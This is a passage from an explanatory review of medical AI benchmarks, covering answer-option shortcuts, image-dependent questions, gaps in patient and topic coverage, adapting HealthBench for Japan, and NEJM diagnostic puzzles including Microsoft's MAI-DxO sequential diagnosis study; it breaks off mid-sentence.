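Wen and colleagues separated several possible shortcuts. They tested eight models on MedQA, MedBullets, the professional-medicine part of MMLU and a set of clinical cases from *JAMA*, and the version in *npj Digital Medicine* (December 2025) adds a fifth benchmark. Five of the models were large, including OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B, and three were small. For the large models, the team drew samples of 100 questions that all five had answered correctly. The small models got questions that all eight had answered correctly. The team then made three kinds of change:

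- They shuffled the options, and in a harder version added options from other questions until there were 26.
- They turned each question into a true-or-false question about a proposed answer, first with the other options still visible and then without them.
- They removed the correct answer and either offered "none of the above" or told the model to reply that way if nothing fitted.

Shuffling the answer options had little effect on most of the large models, but the small ones often changed their answers. The order of the options should not matter to a model that has worked out the answer, so this suggests that the small models had memorised some answers together with their positions. The small models were more consistent on the true-or-false questions, so they often contained the relevant knowledge even where they seemed to have used a shortcut.

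Removing the correct answer from the options caused problems for all eight models. When "none of the above" appeared only in the instructions, most answered correctly less than 40% of the time. Reasoning models were usually more consistent than the models they were built from, but in some cases they were less consistent when the questions had no answer options.

The team's choice of questions affects these figures in both directions. Questions that every model answers correctly tend to be easy, which makes the models look more consistent than they would on a whole benchmark. But a score that starts at 100% can only fall, and some answers would have changed even if the team had repeated the questions unaltered. Wen and colleagues reduced this effect by taking the majority of five replies. They expected people to cope well with most of the changes but did not test any people.

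### Answering without the image

Some questions include an image that the model doesn't need. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six models on image-based quiz cases from *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*). *Nature Medicine* published a later version in June 2026 as *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*. The table gives GPT-5's results from the 2025 version. The rows with 175 questions use *NEJM* cases for which clinicians agreed that the image was essential.

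| Change | Questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the image, *JAMA* | 1,141 | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Remove the image, *NEJM* | 743 | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| Remove the image where it is essential | 175 | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Shuffle the options, no image | 175 | 37.7% | 32.0% |
| Shuffle the options, with image | 175 | 66.3% | 70.9% |
| Replace all wrong options with irrelevant ones, no image | 175 | 37.7% | 20.0% |
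| Replace all wrong options with irrelevant ones, with image | 175 | 66.3% | 90.9% |
| Swap in an image that fits a wrong option | 40 | 83.3% | 51.7% |

The small drop on the *JAMA* questions reflects the questions more than the model. Three clinicians rated each benchmark and judged that the text alone was enough for most *JAMA* cases. A model can legitimately answer such a case without the picture, so its score there is weak evidence of whether it can read a scan.

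The results on the 175 *NEJM* questions are harder to dismiss. The text of these questions is often just "What is the diagnosis?", so a model without the image should get about 20% right by guessing among five options. GPT-5 got 37.7%. When Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones, its score fell to exactly 20%. The original set of options had evidently helped, either because it was in GPT-5's training data or because question writers choose wrong answers in predictable ways. The effect of shuffling is less certain. The score dropped by 5.7 points, or ten questions, without the image but rose by eight questions with it, which may be chance.

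GPT-4o scored 3.4% on the same questions without images, because it usually declined to answer. Automatic scoring therefore ranked it far below models that guessed, although declining would be the safer response in a clinic.

Gu and colleagues read the last row of the table as evidence that models rely on learned links between images and answers. After the swap, the correct answer was the one that matched the new image. A model that repeated its old answers would have scored close to zero, but GPT-5 still got about half right, so it used the new images much of the time. The team also acknowledges that the new images may have been harder to read than the originals.

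Asadi and colleagues went further and trained a text-only model, a small version of Qwen 2.5, to answer questions about chest X-rays. They used the public training questions from ReXVQA, a benchmark with about 696,000 multiple-choice questions, but left out the X-rays. On unpublished test questions, the model scored higher than every leading image-reading model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10%. Qwen 2.5 came out a year before the benchmark, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the test questions. The model must have learned patterns in how the questions and options were written.

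This result shows that a high score on ReXVQA can't establish that a model reads X-rays. It doesn't show that the other models ignored the X-rays, because those models hadn't had the same training. Asadi and colleagues tested general-purpose models separately on six other benchmarks, three of them medical. Without the images, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average, and the share was higher on the medical benchmarks.

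That percentage overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. In this test, one of the medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions. A model that scored 70% with the images would be expected to score 50% by guessing without them, which is 71% of its original accuracy. A fairer measure would subtract the score expected from guessing from both results before comparing them.

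To address this, the team deleted every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image. This cut one medical benchmark, MedXpertQA-MM, from 2,000 questions to 514, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 65.5% to 41.1%. But this benchmark has five options per question, so three models guessing independently would have eliminated about 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³). The method also removes questions in which the text gives legitimate help. Radiologists usually know why a patient is having a scan. In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, adding the clinical context raised the accuracy of a group of models from 10.6% to 24.0%, though the models often based their diagnoses on the symptoms without mentioning anything specific in the image.

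### Are the results out of date?

An obvious objection to these experiments is that they tested old models. Bedi, Wen and their colleagues used models from 2024 and early 2025, and GPT-5 was almost a year old when the stress test appeared in *Nature Medicine*. All of these models have successors, and the experiments suggest that better models cope better. DeepSeek-R1 lost 9 points while Llama lost 38, and Gu and colleagues found improvement between generations even on the altered questions, though they considered it modest.

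Tests of somewhat newer models had mixed results. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compares GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max and a DeepSeek model on cases with added emotional language, contradictions or irrelevant detail. Emotional language lowered GPT-5's score on the study's main index by 39%, from 6.53 to 3.98. GPT-5 alone abandoned a correct judgement in 5 of 40 cases with a contradiction. But all four models remained equally good at recognizing which problem was most urgent, and some changes improved some models' results.

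None of these studies includes a model from the second half of 2026, so the drops for current models could be much smaller. This matters less for the findings on missing images, because those are about flaws in the questions. If the wording of a question about an X-ray gives away the answer, a more capable model will probably be better at picking up the clues, and the question will remain a poor test of reading X-rays until someone rewrites it.

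### Questions that lost a needed fact

Converting exams can also make models look worse than they are. Ren and colleagues examined MedQA while building their own benchmark, MR-Bench, and found many questions that refer to an image the dataset doesn't include. They give five examples but don't say how many such questions there are. One asks which numbered zone on a slide of a boy's spleen protects against certain infections. Another asks what is causing the symptoms of a heart patient whose pressure–volume curve "is shown" next to a normal one. Ren and colleagues also cite earlier work by the developers of Google's Med-Gemini, who found missing information, ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys in MedQA.

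Some questions can be answered without their missing image. In another of the five examples, a man who takes the heart drug amiodarone has a dry cough and crackling sounds in his lungs, and the test-taker must predict the result of a breathing test. The chest X-ray is missing, but a model can answer from the text if it has learned that amiodarone can scar the lungs and that scarred lungs hold less air. The spleen question can't be answered without its slide, because only the slide shows which number marks which zone.

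A few questions with missing images are enough to affect comparisons between high-scoring models. Suppose 4% of a benchmark's questions were unanswerable and each had four options. A model with perfect medical knowledge would get the other 96% right and guess a quarter of the rest correctly, for an expected score of 97%. A model that had memorised the answer key could still reach 100%. Broken questions therefore favour models that have seen the answers, and they penalise any model that points out that the image is missing.

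Questions with missing images also make comparisons with people unfair. Candidates in the original exam could see the images, so their pass rate is based on complete questions, while the model's score is partly based on incomplete ones. Searching for phrases such as "shown below" or "indicated by the arrow" would find many of these questions with little effort. A doctor would then have to decide which of them are still answerable.

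### The case for exams

Exams remain useful despite these problems. They are cheap to run, and every model is marked against the same answer key. They also cover an unusually wide range of topics, and collecting real cases for all the subjects in MedMCQA would take years. Wen and colleagues, who criticise the format at length, still recommend it as a quick way to decide which models to test further.

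Many newer benchmarks ask for written answers and use another language model to mark them, but the scores can depend on which model does the marking. Ren and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini mark the same answers to 500 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations. The answers scored 0.247 when marked by GPT-4.1 and 0.420 when marked by GPT-4.1 mini. Partly for this reason, they made MR-Bench multiple-choice, like the exams, but with eight options, sometimes several correct answers, and cases from hospital records.

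Exams also test knowledge that practice requires. A model that doesn't know which drugs harm a fetus can't safely advise a pregnant patient, however well it converses. This makes a low score more informative than a high one. In the tests by Wen and colleagues, the two smallest models scored 54% and 55% on MedQA, below the usual pass mark of about 60%, which is a good reason not to use them for medical advice. Models with higher scores on the original questions also tended to answer the altered ones more consistently.

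Exams have become less useful for choosing between the best models. Cirkel and colleagues note that the differences between leading systems' scores shrink as those scores approach the maximum. If every model on a hospital's shortlist scores above 95%, the results show that they all have extensive medical knowledge, but the hospital needs other questions to choose between them.

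## Which patients, diseases and requests the question sets contain

Some benchmarks use questions that members of the public typed into search engines, posted on forums or might ask a chatbot. Their developers publish the number of questions and the models' scores, but rarely say how many questions concern children, long-term illness or test results. Without those counts, nobody can calculate the mix effect or reweight a score for a particular use.

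Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026), in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, counted them for six public benchmarks. The authors, who all work for Apple, started with 20,034 queries. They removed 1,327 that seemed to come from health professionals, nearly all of them in HealthBench, and analysed the other 18,707:

- 6,663 short questions of the kind people type into a search engine (HealthSearchQA and MashQA)
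- 5,081 posts from an online medical forum, typically about 150 words long (MedRedQA)
- 3,692 simulated conversations with a chatbot (HealthBench)
- 3,271 prompts about sleep and fitness data (two sets from Google's Fitbit)

### How the labelling worked

GPT-5.2 labelled each query in 16 fields, including the patient's age group, the medical topic, the level of risk, any test results in the text and what the person wanted. The resulting description of a benchmark is called its query profile. The Fitbit prompts all have the same format, so a simple program labelled them instead.

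To check the labels, the team gave Claude Opus 4.5 the same instructions for the HealthBench queries. The two models agreed on 90% of labels on average, with 98.6% agreement on age group and 83.7% on the main type of request. According to the main text, the overall distributions did not differ significantly, but the supplement lists five fields where they did, including medical specialty and care setting. The main type of request is not among the five, so its shares would probably be similar with Claude's labels.

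Two physicians also reviewed the labels for risk, topic and request on 80 HealthBench queries, and judged 97% of GPT-5.2's labels reasonable. The models had disagreed on half of these queries, so the sample was harder than average. But a reasonable label isn't always the best one, and the physicians did not review any search queries or forum posts, which make up 63% of the total.

### Requests compared with visits to the doctor

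Rajkomar and colleagues compared the types of request with the main reasons for doctor's office visits recorded in a national US survey. The table also gives the shares for three of the six benchmarks.

| Type of request | All six | HealthSearchQA | MedRedQA | HealthBench | US office visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managing a chronic disease | 5.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 8.0% | 39% |
| Prevention and screening | 2.7% | 0.2% | 2.5% | 7.2% | 23% |
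| Checking symptoms | 24.2% | 12.0% | 52.3% | 37.5% | 24% |
| Medication | 9.0% | 0.3% | 12.0% | 19.7% | no such category |
| Tests and their results | 4.8% | 0.2% | 13.8% | 3.1% | no such category |
| Learning about a health topic | 29.3% | 83.4% | 3.0% | 7.7% | no such category |
| Wellness and lifestyle | 20.8% | 1.5% | 1.4% | 7.3% | no such category |

Chronic disease is seven times as common among the visits as among the queries, and prevention is more than eight times as common. Only the share of symptom checks matches, and that is a coincidence of pooling the benchmarks, because no single benchmark has a share close to 24%.

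The pooled shares are a poor guide to any particular score. Nobody reports a model's result on all six benchmarks combined, and the shares depend on how many items each benchmark has. The Fitbit prompts, for example, come from only 857 invented cases, each expanded into three or five prompts. Without them, chronic disease rises to 6.7% of the total and prevention to 3.3%. HealthBench's own figures, 8.0% for chronic disease and 7.2% for prevention, are a better guide to a HealthBench score.

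The categories don't match well either. Each query has only one main type of request, so a question about the dose of a diabetes drug probably counts as a medication question, while an appointment about the same dose would probably count as chronic disease in the survey. If every question about medication or tests came from someone with a chronic disease, the chronic share would be 19% for all six benchmarks and 31% for HealthBench. The true shares are certainly lower, but the gap between HealthBench and the survey is probably much smaller than the difference between 8% and 39%.

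Visits to doctors may also be the wrong standard for benchmarks of consumer chatbots. People make appointments for vaccinations, prescriptions and examinations, which a chatbot can't provide, and they ask chatbots about things they would never take to a doctor. Rajkomar and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings are not directly equivalent. They cite an analysis of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. Nearly one in five of those conversations concerned the user's own symptoms or the management of a condition. Symptom checks and chronic disease together make up almost 30% of queries in the six benchmarks. The definitions differ, but compared with the Copilot conversations, the benchmarks have no obvious shortage of these requests. The survey of visits is the better guide for a model that will answer patients' messages at a general practice, and compared with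 that survey, the benchmarks do have too few such requests.

### Older adults and children

Of the queries, 4.6% are about people over 65 and 6.4% are about children. In the US survey, people aged 65 and over visited doctors' offices at more than three times the rate of those aged 18 to 44.

GPT-5.2 could label a patient as old or young only if the text contained a clue, and it counted everyone else as an adult of unspecified age. A typical search query in these sets has seven or eight words, and its author could be 30 or 80. The 4.6% is the share of queries that reveal an older patient, and the share that older people would send may be much higher. The Fitbit prompts, which state an age, account for 659 of the 861 queries about older adults. Without them, the 4.6% falls to 1.3%.

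For testing a model, the information in a query matters more than who wrote it. If a question about a painkiller doesn't mention that the patient is 85, has weak kidneys and takes eight other drugs, it can at best test whether the model asks about these facts, not whether it would take them into account.

### Test results, medical records and suicidal thoughts

Laboratory results appear in 5.2% of the queries, and text copied directly from a medical record appears in 0.6%. Most of these are forum posts. HealthBench has 82 queries with laboratory results and 17 with text from a record, so a model's overall score would hardly change if it misread all of them.

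Suicidal thoughts come up in 73 queries, of which 62 are forum posts and 9 belong to the newest group of benchmarks, HealthBench and the Fitbit sets. Only 4 of the 73 are conversations with several turns, which is how a person in crisis would usually talk to a chatbot. Counting only queries labeled with suicidal thoughts as their main topic gives 40, 12 of them in HealthBench. Nine or twelve queries are far too few to estimate how often a model fails. If a model handled all nine well, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 28%, at 95% confidence. Developers may have their own unpublished tests for such conversations.

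### Small shares and small numbers

HealthBench has 297 queries about managing a chronic disease, enough to estimate a model's average score on them to within roughly 6 points. Rajkomar and colleagues' statement that benchmarks provide "no evaluation evidence for these categories at all" is therefore too strong for chronic disease, though it is nearly true of conversations about suicide. A general practice could reweight the benchmark if it had the scores for each type of request. Anyone with a model's results on each query could calculate these scores using the labels the team has released.

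The study did not test any models, so it shows where evidence is thin but not whether models do worse there. An open review on PREreview, a site for public comments on preprints, called for an experiment comparing a leading model's performance on the neglected types and on standard queries, and for a check of how far the counts would change with finer categories. Rajkomar and colleagues compare their proposal to the reporting rules for clinical trials, which have to describe who took part even if nobody has shown that the treatment works less well in the people they excluded. A query profile would similarly let readers judge whether the patients in a benchmark resemble their own. Producing one takes little human work, because a language model can do most of the labelling.

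### Disease groups and specialties in 56 benchmarks

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked at a wider range of benchmarks in less detail in *Beyond the Leaderboard*. Their checklist, MedCheck, has 46 criteria for how developers design, build, validate and maintain a medical benchmark. They applied it to 56 benchmarks dating from 2018 to mid-2025, including MedQA, PubMedQA, HealthBench and several collections of medical images. A language model proposed scores based on each benchmark's public documents, and three researchers checked and corrected them. They judged 37 of the 56 benchmarks insufficiently diverse or representative.

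Diseases of the muscles, bones and connective tissue appeared most often (16 benchmarks), followed by skin diseases (15), respiratory diseases (14) and cancers (13). Mental, immune and blood disorders appeared much less often. The most common specialties were surgery (12), general practice (11) and medical imaging (9), while rehabilitation, occupational health and child health care were rare. Chen and colleagues point out that the common disease groups have plenty of public X-rays, scans and tissue slides. Depression is harder to turn into test items because the evidence for it comes from interviews and questionnaires.

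On average, a benchmark covered 21.8% of the disease groups and specialties on the team's lists. A low figure isn't necessarily a fault, since a benchmark of chest X-rays has no reason to include psychiatry. The audit also counts benchmarks rather than questions, so a set with five skin questions counts as much as one with five thousand. The counts look low, since licensing exams cover nearly every disease group and the 56 benchmarks include several sets of exam questions. The auditors probably counted only the groups that a benchmark's documents mention.

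Few of the 56 benchmarks cover mental health as a disease group, but almost 10% of the consumer queries in the Apple study mention a mental or behavioural condition, most often anxiety. Consumer benchmarks therefore have many questions about worry and low mood, but hardly any about a person in immediate danger.

### Dementia questions without caregivers

In *ADRD-Bench*, Zhao, Nabrzyski and colleagues (2026) searched 12 public benchmarks for terms such as "dementia" and "Alzheimer's". They found 98 matches in MedQA (0.77% of its questions), 1,148 in MedMCQA (0.59%) and 46 in HealthBench (0.92%). They consider these shares very small for a group of diseases that affects 57 million people, but 57 million is about 0.7% of the world's population, so the shares roughly match how common the diseases are. The search could also miss cases that describe dementia without naming it, and it could count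 unrelated questions, because one of the search terms, "AD", can also stand for "autosomal dominant", a pattern of inheritance.

Zhao and colleagues combined 1,352 dementia questions from seven benchmarks and found only seven about caregiving. Families need to know what to do when a relative becomes aggressive or stops following a conversation, but exams for doctors seldom cover this. The team therefore wrote 149 new questions based on the teaching materials of a long-running US dementia care programme, and the programme's lead designer reviewed them.

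They tested 33 models on both sets. Four of the five closed models did better on the new questions than on the old ones. GPT-5.2 rose from 89.6% to 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.5 from 91.4% to 92.6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 91.4% to 89.9%. So these models are not generally weaker on caregiving questions, and leaving those questions out may have slightly lowered some of their scores. However, the comparison favors the models because 120 of the new questions are true-or-false, and a blind guess is right half the time. On the 29 new multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.2 scored 96.6% and Gemini 79.3%.

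Models' scores on the old questions also gave some indication of how they would rank on the new ones. The correlation between the two scores was 0.68 across all 33 models, but only 0.27 among the 15 general-purpose open-weight models.

Some of the errors concern judgement more than facts. One question asks what to do if a person with dementia breaks eye contact during a conversation. Most models (79%) chose to move back into the person's line of sight. The expected answer is to pause and try again later, because the person may be overwhelmed. Other errors have more to do with how the question is worded. The statement "The Alzheimer's patient is unable to perform basic activities of daily living" is meant to be false, because people in the early stages usually can perform them. But the statement doesn't mention a stage, and 85% of models answered "true".

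### Accuracy by specialty

*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that accuracy varies across medicine. Its 2,756 cases come from four online medical communities, two in English and two in Chinese, where verified doctors answer questions. A language model turned each doctor's answer into about six criteria, and GPT-4.1 checked which criteria another model's answer met. New cases are added every week. GPT-5.2 scored highest of the 38 models tested, at 39.2%.

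Models did consistently better in gastroenterology and emergency medicine than in dentistry, children's surgery and allergy. Yan and colleagues suggest that training data contain less about the rarer fields. This is plausible, but the cases may also differ in difficulty. For example, the team kept only text, and a dental problem may be harder to assess without a picture. Some specialties also have few cases. Digestive and liver diseases account for 375, while the average for the 38 specialties is 73. The scoring is also uncertain, because it correlated at only 0.54 with doctors' own scores in a sample of 50 cases.

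On LiveMedBench, even the best models often failed to ask for missing information before giving advice. Only 4.5% of the cases test this skill, so the weakness barely affects the overall score. It would appear far more often in a service whose users tend to write one vague sentence.

Yan and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to classify the errors in the 100 lowest-scoring cases for each of six models. The most common error, found in 35 to 48 cases per model, was failing to use details about the patient, such as other illnesses or drugs that make the usual treatment unsafe. Short questions without such details can't reveal this error. According to the Apple study's labels, 86% of the consumer queries in HealthBench contain little context.

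The choice of cases can affect which model looks better. On HealthBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 35%. On LiveMedBench, Claude was slightly ahead, with 17.0% to Gemini's 16.1%. The two benchmarks also use different criteria, so the cases alone may not explain the change in ranking.

LiveMedBench's developers designed it mainly to avoid contamination. Of the 38 models, 32 scored lower on cases that appeared after their training data ended than on the full set, by at most 4 points. The developers attribute this to contamination and outdated knowledge, though the newer cases may also differ in topic or difficulty. Urology and psychiatry are the second and third most common specialties in the set. The developers say the mix of specialties reflects how common diseases are in the real world, but these high ranks may partly reflect what people prefer to ask about anonymously.

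### Other languages and countries

English appears in 45 of the 56 benchmarks that Chen and colleagues audited, and Chinese in 17. Languages such as Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Portuguese and Russian appear in two to six each. In the Apple study, 96.4% of the queries are in English, and all the others come from HealthBench. COVID-19 comes up in 365 queries, malaria in 39 and tuberculosis in 25, although the latter two together kill more than 1.8 million people a year. This matters little for a chatbot used in Ohio, but a health service in Nigeria would learn very little from these queries about how well a model answers questions on malaria.

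Language and country are separate problems. The best models answer over 98% of German licensing questions correctly, so using a widely written language other than English does not necessarily lower their scores. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) cites Li and colleagues' finding that models do worse outside English on clinical questions that depend on local conditions. LiveMedBench could provide further evidence, but Yan and colleagues combine its English and Chinese cases in one score.

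Translating an English benchmark adds questions in another language but keeps the medicine of the original country. Hisada and colleagues studied the consequences by adapting 79 HealthBench consultations for Japan. The scoring criteria needed many kinds of changes:

- The number for an ambulance became 119.
- Japanese guidelines replaced American ones for the stages of high blood pressure.
- A criterion about an insurer's list of approved providers became one about screening through local authorities, employers or health insurance.
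- Where the original expected one type of heparin, a drug against blood clots, the Japanese version expects another.

Adapting a criterion for Japan sometimes requires more than changing a product's name. One criterion penalises a false statement about the ingredients of a cough syrup. The corresponding Japanese product has different ingredients, so if only the name were changed, the criterion would penalise a statement that is true of the Japanese product. The team had to rewrite the criterion to preserve its purpose.

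A language model drafted the changes from Japanese guidelines, package inserts and other official sources. For each criterion, a specialist then accepted the draft, kept the plain translation or rewrote the criterion, and two other doctors reviewed the result. The specialists accepted the draft for 80.7% of criteria, kept the translation for 14.5% and rewrote 4.4%. Adapting a benchmark can therefore take much less of doctors' time than writing a new one, although the adapted version still reflects the original developers' choice of situations.

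Hisada and colleagues then scored 18 models on the translated and adapted versions. The rankings were similar (Kendall correlation 0.817), with about 14 of the 153 pairs of models changing places, and average scores moved by less than 3 points. But on criteria whose wording had changed, 17.7% of individual verdicts changed too. Grading the same answers twice changes about 7.3% of verdicts by chance, so the adaptation probably accounts for more than half of the changes. Models incurred penalties 7.1 percentage points less often under the negative criteria adapted to Japan than under the translated versions of those criteria.

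The team chose the 79 consultations partly by how much adaptation they seemed to need, so these percentages may not apply to all of HealthBench. A Japanese hospital could probably use the translated version to shortlist models. If it then checked the failed criteria to judge a model's safety, it would find that some apparent errors were correct advice for patients in Japan.

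## Test cases chosen because they are difficult

Licensing exams have to let competent students pass, so they contain many straightforward cases. Researchers who want a harder test often use cases that would puzzle an experienced doctor. The best-known source is the *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*), and developers have tested diagnostic software on its published puzzles since the 1950s. Language models now solve far more of these puzzles than the doctors in the same studies. How far these results apply to ordinary patients depends on how the journal and the researchers chose the cases, and on how the researchers chose the doctors.

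### The journal's case conferences

At a clinicopathological conference, an expert physician hears a patient's history and first test results and reasons from them to a diagnosis, starting with a differential diagnosis, which is a list of diseases that could explain the findings. *NEJM* publishes lightly edited transcripts of these conferences at Massachusetts General Hospital. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2023) describes the published cases as generally being puzzles that end with a definitive diagnosis confirmed by pathology, for instance by examining tissue under a microscope.

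The cases have advantages as test items. The answer is based on physical evidence, which is more reliable than an exam board's opinion. The history alone typically runs to about 1,000 words, so a model has to find the important facts in a long text. It also has to answer without a list of options to choose from.

But a case has to be a good puzzle to get into the series. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) used 304 consecutive cases and noted that none of the patients was healthy or had a harmless condition. The cases include a few common diseases, such as Covid-19 pneumonia, alongside rare ones, such as a tumour that caused low blood sugar in a newborn. Illnesses that clear up before anyone finds the cause are common in general practice but missing from the series, because each case needs a known diagnosis.

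A solver who knows that a case was published can also infer that the patient has a disease, that somebody identified it, and that the first diagnosis that comes to mind is probably wrong. Suppose that a set of symptoms comes from a common disease in 99% of patients and from a rare one in 1%. If a journal publishes one in 10,000 of the common cases and one in 100 of the rare ones, the rare disease will account for about half of the published cases. A solver who always named the rare disease would then be right about half of the published cases, but only 1% of the patients who came to a clinic with those symptoms.

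Doctors spend years learning to suspect common diseases first, and that habit loses them points on cases chosen for their difficulty, while a model that suspects rare diseases too readily would gain points. As with the spectrum effect in diagnostic tests, results from one range of patients are therefore a poor guide to results from another.

### Which cases the researchers keep

Researchers then make their own selection from the series. McDuff and colleagues, who worked at Google, considered 326 cases published between June 2013 and August 2023. They excluded 23 because these were mainly about managing the patient's illness. That leaves 303, which matches the sum of the yearly counts they list, but they report results for 302.

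The 23 excluded cases were the ones that could have shown whether a model chooses treatments well. Of the cases that remained, 159 were in internal medicine, 42 in neurology, 33 in paediatrics and 10 in psychiatry. The team also truncated each article to remove the expert's discussion and any later scans or biopsies that would have revealed the answer.

Google's model, a version of PaLM 2 with extra medical training, listed ten possible diagnoses for each case. The correct diagnosis was on the list in 59.1% of cases and at the top in 29%. Unaided internists, who could list up to ten, included it in 33.6%. The doctors had an advantage in that they could look at the admission scans and tables of laboratory results, while the model got only the text.

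The number of guesses allowed can change a score as much as the choice of cases. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) gave 143 of the journal's cases from 2021 to 2024 to o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. The same answers can be reported as a score of 52% if only the first diagnosis counts, 78.3% if the correct diagnosis can appear anywhere in the model's list, or 97.9% if lists that were very close or potentially helpful also get credit.

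### Making the model ask for the facts

In these studies the model received the whole history at once. Most medical AI systems work that way, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). A doctor starts with much less information and has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. Nori and colleagues at Microsoft therefore turned their 304 cases, published between 2017 and 2025, into simulated consultations called the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark.

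Each consultation opens with two or three sentences. In one, a 29-year-old woman has a sore throat with swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, and antibiotics haven't helped. The solver can ask questions, order specific tests or commit to one final diagnosis. Three pieces of software run the simulation:

- The gatekeeper, a language model that has read the full article, releases a finding only when the solver asks for it. It refuses vague requests and doesn't interpret results.
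- The judge, another language model, compares the final diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct and means that treatment would be largely the same.
- The cost estimator charges $300 for each visit, however many questions the solver asks in it. It converts test orders into US billing codes and looks up their prices in one large health system's 2023 list.

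Solvers often ordered tests that the real patient never had. At first the gatekeeper replied that the result was not available, but this revealed which lines of inquiry the original doctors had not pursued. The team then changed the gatekeeper so that it made up a plausible result consistent with the rest of the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, flagged eight as possible problems and found none that revealed the diagnosis. They also checked the judge's decisions on 112 diagnoses and disagreed with five, mostly because the judge had been too strict.

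These checks suggest that the simulation runs as intended, though it leaves out some of the difficulties of hospital care. The gatekeeper answers in clinical language, and the results it invents agree with the case, whereas real tests are sometimes wrong. The simulation also omits delays, such as a three-day wait for a result while the patient gets sicker.

Microsoft's own solver, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, the second picks tests to distinguish between them, and the third argues against the leading diagnosis. The fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the fifth checks the panel's work for errors. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model treated an antibiotic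 as the likely cause, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and solved the case for $795.

For comparison, the team recruited 21 physicians in the US and UK with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They used the same gatekeeper through a chat window but could not use search engines, language models or other online sources, because they could have found the answers in the *NEJM* articles online.

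| Solver | Correct diagnoses | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians, no online sources | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, limited budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The physicians worked only on the 56 newest cases, while the figures for the AI systems cover all 304. The AI systems tended to do slightly better on the newest cases, so this difference doesn't explain the gap. Memorisation is also an unlikely explanation, because most of the newest cases appeared after the models' training data ended.

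Nearly all of the accuracy comes from o3 itself. The panel adds one to seven points, but it helps more by reaching a similar accuracy with fewer or cheaper tests.

### Hard cases and emergency admissions

*Science* published a later version of the study in October 2026, which Microsoft announced under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence*. According to *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), MAI-DxO now diagnosed 83% of the 304 *NEJM* cases correctly. Physicians without reference materials diagnosed 22% correctly, and those who could use textbooks and internet searches diagnosed 36%. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the strongest results came with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and much of the improvement again came from the stronger underlying models.

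The new version also tests the system on more typical cases, drawn from US emergency admissions. MAI-DxO was right in 80% of them and physicians in 47%. This answers part of the objection to the journal's puzzles, since the system's lead does not depend on editors choosing unusual cases. But the puzzles seem to have exaggerated the lead, which fell from 47 points to 33 on the typical cases. The physicians did 11 points better than those with references had done on the puzzles, and the system did 3 points worse. If the physicians in the two comparisons were similar and had similar aids, selecting for difficulty lowered the physicians' accuracy more than the system's.

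Surprisingly, the system did no better on more ordinary cases. This may be because hospital records often lack the pathology-proven diagnosis that the journal requires, so even a perfect solver would sometimes disagree with the diagnosis on file.

Emergency admissions are still a selected group, because everyone in the set was ill enough to need a hospital bed. The set excludes people whom an emergency department examines and sends home, and nearly everyone who visits a general practice. Nori and colleagues acknowledged that they could not measure false positives on the *NEJM* cases, because every patient had a condition to diagnose. Using a set of admitted patients can reduce this problem only slightly.

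Healthy people matter in evaluating a system that orders tests because they can have abnormal results too. Laboratories usually define the normal range of a blood test so that about 5% of healthy people fall outside it. A healthy person who has seven independent blood tests therefore has a 30% chance of at least one abnormal result (1 − 0.95⁷). The physicians in Microsoft's first study ordered 7.2 tests per case on average, though not all of them were blood tests. On the journal's cases, pursuing every abnormality until it leads to a disease costs money but can only improve accuracy. In a general practice, doing the same could send healthy people for scans and biopsies.

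Microsoft has begun a study with real patients in the emergency department and wards of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. If the study includes people who turn out to be well, it could give the first estimate of how often MAI-DxO raises a false alarm.

### Seventy-six emergency patients

Brodeur and colleagues had already tested an older model on records from that hospital. They selected 76 emergency patients at random and took the text of each record at three stages: when the patient was first assessed for urgency (triage), when an emergency physician had seen them, and when they moved to a ward or intensive care. At each stage, two senior internists and OpenAI's models o1 and GPT-4o each listed up to five diagnoses. Two other senior internists rated the lists without being told who or what had written them, and could hardly ever tell. One answered "can't tell" 94.4% of the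 time.

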